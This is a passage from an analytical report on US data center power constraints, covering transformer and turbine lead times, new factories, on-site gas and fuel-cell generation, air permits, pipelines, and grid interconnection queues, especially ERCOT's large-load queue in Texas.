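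Switchgear arrives sooner. It took 44 weeks on average in the 2025 survey. Foley & Lardner, a law firm, cites 2026 figures from one contractor, Terrapin Construction Group:

- 52–80 weeks for medium-voltage switchgear, the kind that distributes power around a campus
- 40–65 weeks for pad-mount transformers, ground-level units that can supply individual buildings

One contractor's orders can't establish a trend. Even an 80-week wait fits within a two-year construction period if the developer orders before work starts. High-voltage circuit breakers can take longer, and Newkirk and colleagues list them among equipment that often has a multi-year backlog.

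### How fast supply is growing

Wood Mackenzie's *Transformer troubles* estimates that between 2019 and 2025, US demand rose 116% for power transformers and 274% for generator step-up units. It also estimates that the 2025 supply of power transformers, including imports, fell 30% short of demand.

If supply matched demand in 2019, it grew by about half over the next six years, or 7% a year. For every 100 units buyers wanted in 2019, they wanted 216 in 2025, and suppliers could provide 70% of that, or about 151.

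Waits were roughly flat between 2024 and 2025, although a 30% deficit should also have made them longer. If buyers had placed firm orders for all 100 units, the backlog would have grown by 30 units a year. At an output of 70 a year, that would have added 30 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.43 years, or about 22 weeks, to the wait every year. Buyers probably postponed projects or kept old transformers running instead of ordering many of the missing units, or else Wood Mackenzie overestimated demand.

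Data centers are taking a growing share of the supply. In April 2026, Wood Mackenzie forecast that the US market for data center electrical equipment would grow from $20 billion to $65 billion by 2030 (Marshall, 2026, *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B*). Data centers would then account for 40% of the country's power equipment market, up from less than 2% in 2020. At that share, they could increase their purchases at most 2.5-fold by outbidding all other buyers.

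In the forecast, equipment spending rises from $20 billion to $65 billion in 2030, a factor of 3.25. If prices stayed the same and the $20 billion paid for equipment to serve the 8.5 GW that US developers added in 2025, $65 billion would cover about 28 GW in 2030. If the $20 billion paid for the 13.6 GW that Goldman Sachs expects in 2026, $65 billion would cover about 44 GW. Higher prices would lower both estimates. Goldman Sachs expects 36 GW as early as 2027, which would require either much faster growth in equipment sales or large orders in earlier years.

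### A forecast based on copper and steel

Yao and Dvorkin, of Johns Hopkins University, estimate how much grid equipment the United States will need each year to 2030, including replacements. They also estimate how much equipment the industry could make from the available copper, steel and other materials, because manufacturers rarely publish their capacity.

With fast growth in electricity demand, the country falls short by 107 gigavolt-amperes (1 GVA is 1,000 MVA) of grid transformers in 2030, or 14.5% of what it needs. With moderate growth, only transformers built specifically for data centers run short, with about half of the required capacity missing in 2027. The country has enough grid transformers throughout. Yet Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, quotes Dvorkin as expecting transformer shortages by 2030 "even without the most aggressive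 power demand growth".

That result is a poor guide to what developers will be able to buy. In the model, materials go to grid transformers first and to data center equipment last, but Dvorkin himself expects the opposite. "Transformers will first be delivered to whoever can pay the highest premium," he said, according to Tuddenham.

The limit on copper is also doubtful, because data center developers could easily pay more for the metal. In the model, copper runs short from 2027 because transformer makers and other grid suppliers get a share based on past use and can't outbid other industries for more. Data center transformers contain about 280 tons of copper per GVA. Even at a hypothetical price of $20,000 a ton, that copper would cost $5.6 million per GVA, compared with about $38 billion for a data center with a gigawatt of IT power.

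The study is more useful for comparing the effects of policies. If the United States lost 70% of the materials it gets from less reliable trading partners, the transformer shortfall in the fast-growth case would rise from 14.5% to 25%. If utilities instead used sensors to run existing transformers closer to their true limits and needed 10% fewer new ones, the shortfall would fall to 5%.

### New factories

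Manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion to North American transformer production since 2023, according to POWER Magazine. The table lists four of the largest US projects.

| Factory | Product | Planned start | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy, Charlotte, North Carolina | Large power transformers, eventually 57 a year | Early 2027 | $421 million |
| Eaton, Jonesville, South Carolina | Three-phase transformers | 2027 | $340 million |
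| Hitachi Energy, South Boston, Virginia | Large power transformers | 2028 | $457 million |
| Hitachi Energy, Gallman, Mississippi | Power transformers of 10–160 MVA | 2029 | $528 million |

In May 2026, pv magazine reported an increase in the Charlotte investment, which was originally $150 million. The Mississippi plant will double Hitachi's US production of small and medium-sized power transformers (Walton, 2026, *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*). *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026) gives the plant's cost and start date. At existing plants, Hitachi plans to nearly triple its output of large transformers in Varennes, Quebec, and Virginia Transformer aims for a 70% increase in Georgia.

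One factory can supply many data centers. If each 500 MW campus needs five main transformers, the Charlotte plant's 57 units a year would be enough for about 11 campuses, or about 5.7 GW. That is two-thirds of the capacity US developers added in 2025. But each campus also depends on transformers at power plants and elsewhere on the grid, and other customers will want many of the plant's transformers.

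US factories alone are unlikely to close the national gap. Imports were set to supply 80% of large transformers in 2025, according to *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* (Behr, 2025). If suppliers provide 70 of every 100 units that buyers want, only 14 of them come from US factories. Without more imports, domestic output would have to more than triple, to 44 units, just to meet 2025 demand. RMI also judges the announced investments too small to close the gaps expected in 2030. It notes that they mostly expand final assembly and do little to increase the supply of specialized steel, copper and aluminum.

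New plants also take time to reach full output. Foley & Lardner note that a company must build the factory, train its staff and qualify its products with customers. In 2024, Schwartz expected supply problems to ease between 2027 and 2029 and a return to normal to take longer.

### Chinese suppliers and tariffs

Foreign factories can fill the gap sooner, and some of the spare supply comes from China. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that US data center developers bought much more from Chinese manufacturers in the year to June 2026.

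The US government may be closing this route. New restrictions on foreign-made bulk-power (high-voltage grid) equipment could disrupt a trade worth more than $22 billion since 2025, according to *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market* (Kizhakedath, 2026). If the rules cover privately owned substations, developers would lose a source of large transformers just as demand is rising, though they might still be able to import the smaller ones used at the data halls. Chinese factories could keep supplying data centers in other countries, so the restrictions would reduce US capacity more than the world total.

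Tariffs matter less to AI developers than to utilities. In 2025, the United States imposed tariffs of up to 50% on copper, widened its steel and aluminum duties, and raised tariffs on imports from suppliers including Brazil, India and China. But transformers make up only about 5% of a data center's cost, so even a 50% tariff on all of them would add only about 2.5% to the total. Utilities are less able to absorb higher transformer prices. Tariffs on steel and copper also raise costs for the US factories meant to replace imports.

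### A delay or a cap

Waits for large transformers look roughly steady, at two to three years for most buyers and up to four for some. The largest AI companies order early, so the wait mainly affects their scheduling.

Total supply is a harder limit to get around, but data centers have not reached it. If US developers added 36 GW in 2027 and all of that power passed through both a main transformer and a smaller one, they would need about 72 GVA of transformers. In Yao and Dvorkin's fast-growth case, US buyers obtain about 630 GVA of grid transformers in 2030. Much of that capacity is in small units that can't replace a large one, but the comparison suggests that data centers could still get much more capacity by outbidding other buyers.

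However, a developer that outbids its utility for a place in the factory queue may end up with a finished substation and no power line, because the utility needs its own transformers to connect the campus. On-site generation avoids this problem but requires extra transformers on the campus.

Through 2028, most new sites will depend on orders that developers have already placed. The average wait for a power transformer is 128 weeks, so one ordered in December 2026 would arrive in the spring of 2029. New factories will have added little supply by then. A forecast that leaves out transformers will therefore be too high for 2027 and 2028 if it counts sites whose developers have not ordered transformers. The error is probably small for hyperscalers and larger for newcomers. Sites without orders would open late, but the delay would not keep growing unless waits began to lengthen again.

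After 2028, the effect of leaving out transformers depends on the forecast growth rate. If annual additions rise by about 30% a year, roughly in line with Wood Mackenzie's market forecast, the omission should make little difference once the new factories are running. If US additions instead doubled every year from 13.6 GW in 2026, they would reach 218 GW in 2030, about five to eight times the 28–44 GW implied by Wood Mackenzie's forecast. A forecaster who expects growth that fast needs to explain where the transformers will come from.

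## Whether on-site gas turbines can replace a grid connection

A developer that can't get a grid connection soon enough can build its own power plant beside the data center. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) count 75 GW of firm orders for such plants, about a quarter of them placed in the second quarter of 2026. They expect on-site plants to power about 3 GW of IT capacity in US data centers by the end of the year.

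Many operators of these sites still plan to connect to the grid. The most popular approach, called bridge power, is to run on the site's own generators until the utility finishes the connection, then keep them as backup. Operators can also ask for a smaller connection. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000 MW data center with 1,200 MW of generators and a 250 MW grid connection. It needs only a quarter of the usual grid capacity, but if all its generators failed at once, it would have to cut its power use by 750 MW.

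### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

Heavy-duty gas turbines are the largest gas-fueled generators, and until recently only power companies had much reason to buy them. Aeroderivative turbines, which are smaller, are jet engines adapted to drive a generator. Industrial turbines are about the same size as aeroderivatives but are designed for use on the ground and have simpler parts. Reciprocating engines burn gas in cylinders, as a car engine burns gasoline. Fuel cells generate electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

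| Equipment | Size of one unit | Wait for delivery | Installation | Cost per kW, installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty turbine | about 400 MW | 2031 or later | 24–30 months | about $2,200 (combined cycle) |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks | $1,700–2,000 |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | weeks | $1,500–1,800 |
| Medium-speed engine | 7–20 MW | 15–24 months | up to 10 months | $1,700–2,000 |
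| High-speed engine | 3–5 MW | 15–24 months | weeks, if truck-mounted | $1,700–2,000 |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | depends on Bloom Energy, the main supplier | weeks | $3,000–4,000 |

Most of these figures come from Pandey and colleagues and date from December 2025. The waits for smaller turbines are probably longer now. By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues found that turbine makers' first open slots were after 2030, because data centers compete with utilities for turbines. Utilities buy far fewer engines than turbines, so data center developers have been switching to engines.

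The US grid supplies power about 99.93% of the time, with roughly six hours of outages a year. A plant without a grid connection needs spare machines to match that. A common standard is to have enough machines to keep the site fully powered when one breaks down while another is out for maintenance. For a 200 MW site, Pandey and colleagues suggest either nine 30 MW turbines (270 MW in total) or 26 engines of 11 MW each (286 MW). One 400 MW turbine could power the whole site, but two spares would bring the total to 1,200 MW. Large turbines therefore make more sense with smaller machines, batteries or the grid as backup.

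A drawback of small engines is maintenance. A 500 MW campus with 750 MW of generators would need about 176 engines of 4.25 MW. If each needed a minor service every 2,000 running hours, staff would do 10 to 15 services a week.

AI training also causes rapid swings in power demand. At xAI's first Memphis data center, demand swung by 10–20 MW several times a second, which can wear out the shafts of turbines and generators. On a large grid, thousands of other machines help absorb such swings. xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to help absorb them. Batteries seem to be becoming a standard part of on-site gas plants. The chief financial officer of Liberty Energy, a power supplier, said that battery power averaged half of gas capacity across its data center clients.

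Solar panels with batteries need no gas supply. Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a small data center in Sparks, Nevada, this way since June 2025, with 12 MW of panels, 63 megawatt-hours (MWh) of used car batteries and the grid as backup. The data center had power 99.2% of the time over seven months, equivalent to about 70 hours of outages a year.

If a 500 MW campus drew 350 MW on average, its batteries would have to hold 4,900 MWh to cover a 14-hour night, nearly 80 times as much as those in Sparks. Solar panels typically average about a quarter of their rated output over a year, so the campus would need at least 1,400 MW of them, and more to get through cloudy weeks. For a site this large, solar is more likely to reduce gas use than to replace the gas plant.

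### How far ahead the turbine makers have sold out

GE Vernova's order book, counting both firm orders and slot reservations, roughly doubled in a year, from 62 GW at the end of September 2025 to 122 GW in September 2026. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, had expected the total to approach 70 GW by December 2025, according to Utility Dive, but it reached 83 GW by the end of that year and 116 GW in June 2026.

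The June figure consisted of 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of reservations (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026). The company planned to reach annual output of 20 GW in the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. The table shows cumulative planned output from mid-2026, using midpoints for 2027 and 2029.

| Period | Planned output | Total since mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 | 10 GW | 10 GW |
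| 2027 | 22 GW | 32 GW |
| 2028 | 24 GW | 56 GW |
| 2029 | 27 GW | 83 GW |
| 2030 | 30 GW | 113 GW |

The 116 GW would keep the factories fully booked until about the end of 2030, and the 122 GW under contract in September would keep them booked until mid-2031. If output stayed at 20 GW a year, the 122 GW would take until late 2032 to build, so the planned expansion shortens the queue by about a year and a half.

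GE Vernova's two main rivals also have long backlogs. In August 2026, Jaffe (2026) put them at 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large turbines. Siemens Energy was making about 20 GW a year in 2025 and plans to exceed 30 GW a year by 2028–2030. Clearing its 69 GW would take until roughly the end of 2029 at 20 GW a year, or late 2028 at 30 GW a year.

New gas turbine orders may have peaked. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*, reports that GE Vernova CEO Scott Strazik told investors in October that turbine orders and reservations had slowed. The company's order book grew by 6 GW in the third quarter while it shipped 5 GW, which implies about 11 GW of new contracts, compared with 20 GW in the second quarter. One slow quarter isn't enough to tell whether customers want fewer turbines or just don't want to pay a deposit for one that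 arrives in 2032.

Some of the orders are speculative. Holbrook and colleagues describe buyers who have paid deposits on turbines, mainly from GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, without having a data center to power. If a fifth of GE Vernova's 63 GW of reservations were cancelled, that would free up about five months of output at the 2030 rate. But many of these buyers will probably resell their places in the queue. In one such sale, the buyer paid 16% more than the factory price, or 46% more with all costs included.

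The share of this equipment meant for data centers is hard to determine. The 75 GW of on-site orders includes about 4 GW of fuel cells, which leaves at most 71 GW of turbines and engines. If all of that were turbines from the three largest makers, it would be about a third of the 220 GW they had under contract in mid-2026. The true share for on-site plants must be lower, because developers have also bought many engines. But utilities buy turbines for data centers too. Entergy, for example, is building gas plants in Louisiana that will supply Meta's Hyperion campus through the grid. With utility plants like these included, the total share for data centers could well exceed a third.

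### Why turbine makers expand cautiously

Turbine makers have seen demand collapse twice since the late 1990s. From 1997 to 2002, several US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and many people expected the internet to use huge amounts of power. New power companies ordered turbines in bulk. GE shipped over 60 GW of turbines in 2001, and Siemens peaked at more than 20 GW in 2002. Orders fell sharply after the dot-com bubble burst and the energy trader Enron collapsed.

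Sales later settled at about 20 GW a year for GE and 15 GW for Siemens. Both companies' annual sales fell below 10 GW at some point between 2017 and 2022. Pandey and colleagues think memories of these two busts explain much of the industry's caution. Even GE Vernova's target for 2030 is only half of what GE shipped in 2001, and in 2025 the company planned to raise output by adding staff and machines but no factory space.

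The manufacturers can afford to do more, but they are returning much of their cash to shareholders. Siemens Energy's cash flow before tax nearly doubled to €8.8 billion in its 2026 financial year, and it announced up to €9 billion in additional share buybacks, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026). Phillips (2026) reports in *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group* that GE Vernova doubled its buyback program to $20 billion.

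Makers of engines and fuel cells are expanding faster. Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, expects to go from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. Engines run at lower temperatures than turbines, so they need much less of the scarce nickel alloy used in turbine blades. Holbrook and colleagues now count 22 manufacturers with orders of several hundred megawatts for off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier.

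### Air permits and gas pipelines

A gas plant needs an air permit, and the type depends on its potential to emit, which is the pollution it would release in a year of running at full output. For turbines and engines, the main concern is usually nitrogen oxides. A plant that could emit more than 250 US tons a year of any one pollutant needs a full federal review, and the limit is lower for some plants, including combined-cycle ones. For this review, the developer has to install the best available pollution controls, model the plant's effect on local air and usually supply a year of monitoring data.

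With good controls, a gas plant might emit 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. For 250 MW of steady output:

250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g ≈ 219 metric tons, or 241 US tons

A 500 MW campus would emit about 480 tons at full load, or 340 tons at an average load of 350 MW, so it would need the full review at either load. The limit can be much lower in areas with polluted air. In Dallas and Houston it is 25 tons, which a 26 MW plant would reach.

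Developers can stay under the emissions limit by accepting a legally binding cap on fuel or running hours, but a data center needs power all year. Fuel cells are a better option because they emit very little nitrogen oxide. In Texas, a proposed 560 MW fuel cell plant got its air permit in under four weeks for a $900 fee. The permit is weak evidence that anyone will build the plant, since the developer did not need a tenant, financing or a gas supply to get it.

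The campus also needs a pipeline with enough spare capacity. Nexus, a Texas developer, has contracted for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, enough for about 750 MW of engines. At that rate, a 500 MW campus would need 100 million cubic feet a day. Nexus has applied for an air permit for 5,230 MW, about seven times what its contracted gas could supply, so the contract is a much better indication of how much capacity it can run.

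Pipelines within Texas need only state approval, apart from federal permits for water crossings. Some data center developers build their own, but a private pipeline company can't force landowners to let it through, so one refusal can mean a new route. Pipelines under federal jurisdiction take longer. In Louisiana, a 13-mile pipeline for the plants that will serve Meta's campus should take 19 months from the federal application in July 2026 to the start of service, assuming no major dispute.

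### Project Jupiter

STACK Infrastructure is developing Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus for Oracle with 1.3 GW of IT capacity for OpenAI. In November 2025, the developer applied for permits for two gas plants on the campus, East and West. The West plant alone would have had 54 turbines and a capacity of 1,677 MW.

Each plant would have counted as a separate source of pollution, with emissions just below the 250-ton limit. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, the state's environment department found that the East plant could emit 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and the West plant 388. The developer promised to cap these emissions at 248.90 and 249.97 tons. The department considered caps so close to the limit unenforceable, and the developer lowered both to 245 tons. The department then accepted the applications as complete, but it received about 7,155 public comments and ordered a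 hearing.

The developer withdrew both applications in April 2026 and applied to install 2.45 GW of Bloom fuel cells instead. These would emit about 37 tons a year, well below the 250-ton limit. But the fuel cells still depended on the pipeline that New Mexico had refused to let cross state land. Federal regulators opened a full review of the pipeline in May, which made the contract's August 15 start date impossible to meet, and Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate of first power to 2029.

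The outlook has improved since then. On August 14, the pipeline company set a new target of February 2027. In September, Holbrook and colleagues, also writing for SemiAnalysis, estimated that the first gas would arrive in April or May 2027 and the full supply in mid-2028. They cautioned that federal regulators would have to approve the pipeline unusually fast and that the New Mexico Supreme Court had put the air permit process on hold in August. If the fuel cells could start as soon as gas arrived, the campus would open about half a year after its original target of late 2026. Under the earlier estimate, the delay would be more than two years.

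The fuel cells also carry a technical risk because they can't follow sudden changes in demand on their own. The campus might need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, devices that store and release electricity very quickly, to compensate. The largest existing installation of this kind has 58 MW.

### Sites that got power quickly

Other developers have avoided delays like these. The table lists four sites, with figures mainly from Pandey and colleagues and Holbrook and colleagues.

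| Site | On-site power | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, Memphis, Tennessee | 422 MW of gas turbines | xAI built the first cluster in four months in 2024 |
| xAI, Southaven, Mississippi | 1.2 GW from 41 turbines | Site bought in July 2025, permanent permit in March 2026 |
| Crusoe, Abilene, Texas | 360 MW from ten turbines | Installed by December 2025 |
| Vantage, Shackelford County, Texas | 2.3 GW of small engines | Ordered in October 2025, about to start in September 2026 |

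The Shackelford campus is the best evidence that on-site power can work for a very large site. It has 1.4 GW of IT capacity, slightly more than Project Jupiter, and no grid connection. If it started on schedule, its first engines were running about a year after they were ordered. But the whole campus will need over 500 engines, and the first could start long before the last arrives.

xAI's speed will be harder to copy. It rented turbines that another company already owned, and there are only so many of those. In Southaven, it also ran turbines for months before it had an air permit, because Mississippi exempted "temporary" units for up to a year. Opponents are challenging that exemption in federal court. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency confirmed that federal emission standards apply to all but very small turbines, even portable ones.

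All four sites are in or next to states that made permits or pipelines relatively easy. Project Jupiter had a rich customer and could change its equipment within months, yet it still had to wait for New Mexico and the federal government. Whether a site can generate its own power therefore seems to depend more on the state chosen than on the equipment.

### How much time on-site power saves

In the first section's example, a developer waited four years for the grid, while permits and construction took three. Suppose the same developer orders engines at the start. They take up to 24 months to arrive and another 10 to install, just under three years in total. The air permit can take a year or more and the pipeline about 19 months, but both can go ahead while the factory builds the engines. The campus then opens when construction finishes, after three years instead of four.

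The developer would do better to wait for the grid than to order a heavy-duty turbine, because a turbine ordered in late 2026 would arrive in 2031 at the earliest and need at least two more years of construction. Even engines would lose their time advantage over the grid if the gas pipeline were a couple of years late.

Developers who generate power on site therefore avoid the wait for a grid connection but face several others. They need generating equipment, extra transformers, a permit, gas and skilled workers at the same time. Engine plants require many electricians, who are also needed to wire the data center. Combined-cycle plants require boilermakers, and the United States has only 10,200.

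The cost also keeps out many smaller developers. Holbrook and colleagues estimate it at about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity, or $1.8 billion for the 500 MW campus. Lenders want a tenant before they provide the money, tenants want a credible opening date, and the developer can't offer one without paying deposits on the equipment. An experienced developer with a signed tenant can avoid this problem, so the trade-off is usually worthwhile for a hyperscaler in Texas.

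On-site power will probably make only a modest difference nationally in 2027, and most new data centers will still need the grid. If the 3 GW of IT capacity expected to be powered on site by the end of 2026 doubled in a year, on-site plants would add 3 GW, about a tenth of the 36 GW that Goldman Sachs expects US developers to open in 2027. If it tripled, they would add 6 GW.

On-site power could contribute much more by 2030. If other sites need the same ratio of generators to IT capacity as Shackelford (2.3 GW to 1.4 GW), the 75 GW of generators already on order could power about 46 GW of IT capacity. That is roughly what 3 GW would become after doubling every year for four years. INNIO's planned output of 10 GW a year would support another 6 GW of IT capacity annually. A forecast that accounts for long grid queues but not on-site power would therefore be slightly too low for 2027 and possibly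 far too low for 2030.

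## How long grid connection queues are and how much of them is real

The term "interconnection queue" covers two separate lists, one of power plants waiting to supply electricity to the grid and one of large loads waiting to draw it. Data centers that still need the grid join the second list.

In Texas, the two queues are about the same size. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by the head of the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the state's main grid operator, put the generation queue at 463 GW in June 2026 and the large-load queue at about 474 GW. Each was more than five times ERCOT's record peak demand at the time, which was 85.5 GW.

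### Power plants waiting to connect

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tracks the generation queue in its annual *Queued Up* data. At the end of 2025, 2,061 GW of power plants and storage were waiting to connect to the grid across the United States, according to the American Public Power Association. That was 10% less than a year earlier and well below the peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023.

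Developers will probably never build most of this capacity. Of the capacity they requested between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and they had withdrawn 75%. Withdrawal rates exceed 40% even among projects with a signed connection agreement. If developers built 13% of the current queue, they would add about 270 GW. They could build more than that, because many weak projects have already dropped out.

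In 2025, the median project that was not withdrawn waited well over three years for a connection agreement and more than five years to start operating. A typical plant that joins the queue now will therefore not supply data centers before the end of 2031.

The queue is getting shorter, partly for reasons other than faster processing. Developers withdrew more than 750 GW in 2025, and solar and wind capacity in the queue each fell 19%. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* links the heaviest withdrawals to changes in tax law and to large groups of projects reaching the point where they had to commit or withdraw.

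Gas capacity in the queues, by contrast, grew 86% to 253 GW. That is more than the 220 GW of turbines the three largest makers had under contract worldwide in mid-2026, which means many of these gas plants can't have a turbine on order from any of them.

Signed agreements are better evidence of progress. ERCOT and the California grid operator each signed agreements for more than 30 GW in 2025. Withdrawals then slowed to 245 GW in the first half of 2026, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), while developers added 224 GW of new requests. S&P Global's *Five Key Takeaways from the 2026 US Interconnection Queues Analysis* (2026) finds that over 22% of projects now have an approved agreement.

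### How a connection study works

Works in Progress describes the usual steps for power plants and large loads:

1. The operator adds the project to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and looks for equipment that would overload. This is the system impact study.
2. The operator estimates the cost of the upgrades needed, and the developer decides whether to continue. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this stage.
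3. The operator works out how to connect the site physically and quotes a price for that too.
4. If the developer accepts, it signs an interconnection agreement, and the utility starts building.

When one project withdraws, the grid operator may have to repeat its studies of projects later in the queue. Suppose an area has 500 MW of spare capacity, and three data centers of 300 MW each apply in turn. The first fits, but the second would exceed the limit by 100 MW, so the operator requires it to pay for a new 600 MW line. The study of the third assumes that line will be built and finds that no further upgrade is needed. If the second then withdraws and the line is not built, the first and third together would exceed the limit by 100 MW, so the operator has to study the third again.

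If the second developer then withdraws, the operator removes the line from its plan. Only 200 MW is left for the third data center, which needs 300 MW. The operator has to study that project again, and the third developer's share of the cost rises from nothing to the price of the whole line. If the third developer also withdraws, the next one in the queue faces the same problem.

Many operators now study a group of projects together, which limits the damage when one withdraws. In this example, all three data centers would share the cost of the line. If one left, the other two would still need the line, and each would pay half instead of a third. According to Texas RE's *Large Load Development*, Texas has adopted group studies for large loads because it had too many requests to study one at a time.

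### How Texas reached 498 GW

The total large load in the Texas queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. It passed 410 GW in April 2026. By July 28, the categories that Vegas presented to a Texas House committee added up to about 498 GW across 688 projects.

Data centers make up roughly 90% of the total. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a data center at $30 billion per gigawatt, so building them all would cost over $13 trillion, about 20 times what the largest US technology companies will spend in 2026. Chip factories also couldn't make enough chips to fill them.

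Cheap applications encourage speculative and duplicate requests, and some landowners apply hoping to attract a tenant. Long waits also give developers a reason to join several queues when they aren't sure where they will get power first. The same project can appear in more than one state, so adding up utilities' queues counts it more than once. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that US load requests rose from over 500 GW in December 2025 to more than 1,000 GW by June 2026.

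Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of the Texas requests as "phantom" demand. That is about three-quarters of the 410 GW in the queue in April, a share similar to the 75% of power plant capacity that developers have withdrawn. They don't publish the test they used, but their estimate has some support from ERCOT's April report (ERCOT, 2026), which lists 321 GW of requests for which ERCOT had received no studies. Some of those may be serious projects that had only just applied, so a missing study doesn't prove that a project is phantom.

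The answer to how much of the queue is real depends on the definition of "real":

| Large loads in ERCOT | Capacity |
|---|---|
| All requests, July 2026 | 498 GW |
| Eligible for ERCOT's first group study | 205 GW |
| Eligible as advanced projects ("base load") | 65 GW |
| Projected to connect in the first half of 2027 | 8.8 GW |
| Already running, April 2026 | 5.9 GW |

The 205 GW is still much too high as a forecast of construction. In June, the energy data company Enverus estimated that only 21.7 GW would enter the group study (Haubert, 2026, *ERCOT Large Load*). Enverus may have been too strict, or many of the eligible projects may still fail ERCOT's later checks.

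### How Texas filters the requests

Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires large loads to show that they control a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept terms for cutting their power use. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative filings slowed after the law introduced these requirements. But the total kept rising, and $100,000 is little for a developer planning a $15 billion campus.

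ERCOT's first group study, Batch Zero, sets higher standards. It covers loads of at least 75 MW, which ERCOT sorts into three groups. Base loads are advanced projects that ERCOT takes as given, studied loads compete for the remaining grid capacity, and ERCOT excludes all other loads. Developers of studied loads must post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for a 500 MW campus. A hyperscaler can easily afford that, but a landowner without a customer probably can't.

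Depending on how a project qualifies, its developer may also have to declare that it has ordered equipment with long lead times, signed construction contracts and confirmed who will use the power. Some developers must disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere, which should expose duplicates.

Many of these requirements rested on developers' own declarations. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers in the process. In response, ERCOT asked for more information on every large load not yet running and planned site inspections for projects due to connect soon. It will disqualify projects that fail the check or don't respond. ERCOT (2026) set December 10 as the date for its report.

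The audit also delayed 17 sites that had completed every step except approval, because ERCOT stopped approving new connections for large data centers and cryptocurrency mines until it had verified them. The 17 sites planned to draw up to 6.6 GW over five years, more than all the large loads running in ERCOT in April combined.

ERCOT's engineers can also review only so many applications at a time, and poor ones take up their time. Developers must submit a model of how their site would respond to disturbances on the grid. Of the 290 models ERCOT had reviewed by August, only about 18% were acceptable the first time.

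If ERCOT keeps to its schedule, developers whose projects count as studied loads will learn in April 2027 how much power they can have in each year from 2028 to 2032. A final transmission plan should follow in the fall of 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). A developer that missed the July deadlines has to wait for the next group, Batch 1, even if many competing projects will never be built.

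### How requests enter utility forecasts

ERCOT builds its long-term forecast from data that local utilities provide. ERCOT's *2025 LTLF Report* (2025) divides requests into those from customers who have signed an agreement and made a financial commitment, and those for projects that a utility officer has vouched for in a letter. A letter allows a request to enter the forecast before the customer has signed anything.

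ERCOT itself doesn't believe the resulting forecast. The preliminary 2026 version puts peak demand at 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, the latter more than four times the record of 85.5 GW. The forecast for 2026 alone was about 112 GW, but ERCOT expected a summer peak of only 90.5–98 GW, according to Utility Dive. ERCOT therefore expected growth of 5–12.5 GW above the record, or 19–47% of the 26.5 GW implied by the forecast.

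If the same share of the growth forecast for 2032 arrived, peak demand would rise by about 53–133 GW instead of 282 GW. This is a rough guide, because some of the missing demand will arrive late. But even the low end would increase the Texas peak by more than 60% in a few years.

In May, ERCOT (2026) proposed two ways to reduce the forecast, one of them based on the share of past data center projects that connected. A further discount may be necessary for sites that connect but use less power than they requested. ERCOT (2025) reported that large loads approved for 7.5 GW reached a combined peak of 4.1 GW, or 55%, in October 2025. Some of those sites were probably still installing servers, so the share may rise.

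ERCOT has since postponed the adjusted forecast until it knows which projects count as base load, so the phantom requests have delayed grid planning as well as inflating the numbers. ERCOT (2026) says the wait would also delay its main reliability assessment, and state regulators let it skip its 2026 regional transmission plan.

Individual utilities can be more cautious than ERCOT, whose preliminary forecast for 2029 is more than three times the Texas record for electricity demand. CenterPoint, which serves the Houston area, expects its load to grow 50% by the end of that year (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*).

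Dominion, in Virginia, separates requests by how much the customer has committed. A customer first pays for engineering work, then authorizes construction, and finally signs a contract for electric service. At the end of 2024, Dominion had about 40 GW of data center requests at these three stages, but only about 9 GW had a service contract. Dominion had warned that the largest new customers could wait up to seven years for power, so some of the 31 GW without contracts may have been serious projects that couldn't connect yet.

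Ohio provides the clearest test of how many requests are serious. In 2023, the utility AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio because it was running out of transmission capacity. In July 2025, state regulators approved a tariff that makes large new data centers pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. AEP Ohio's list of requests then shrank from about 30 GW to 13 GW.

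More than half of the demand in AEP Ohio's queue disappeared once customers had to pay for what they reserved. But the utility estimated that its existing transmission lines could supply only about 2.4 GW more, and the remaining requests were still over five times that amount.

### Accepting occasional cuts in supply

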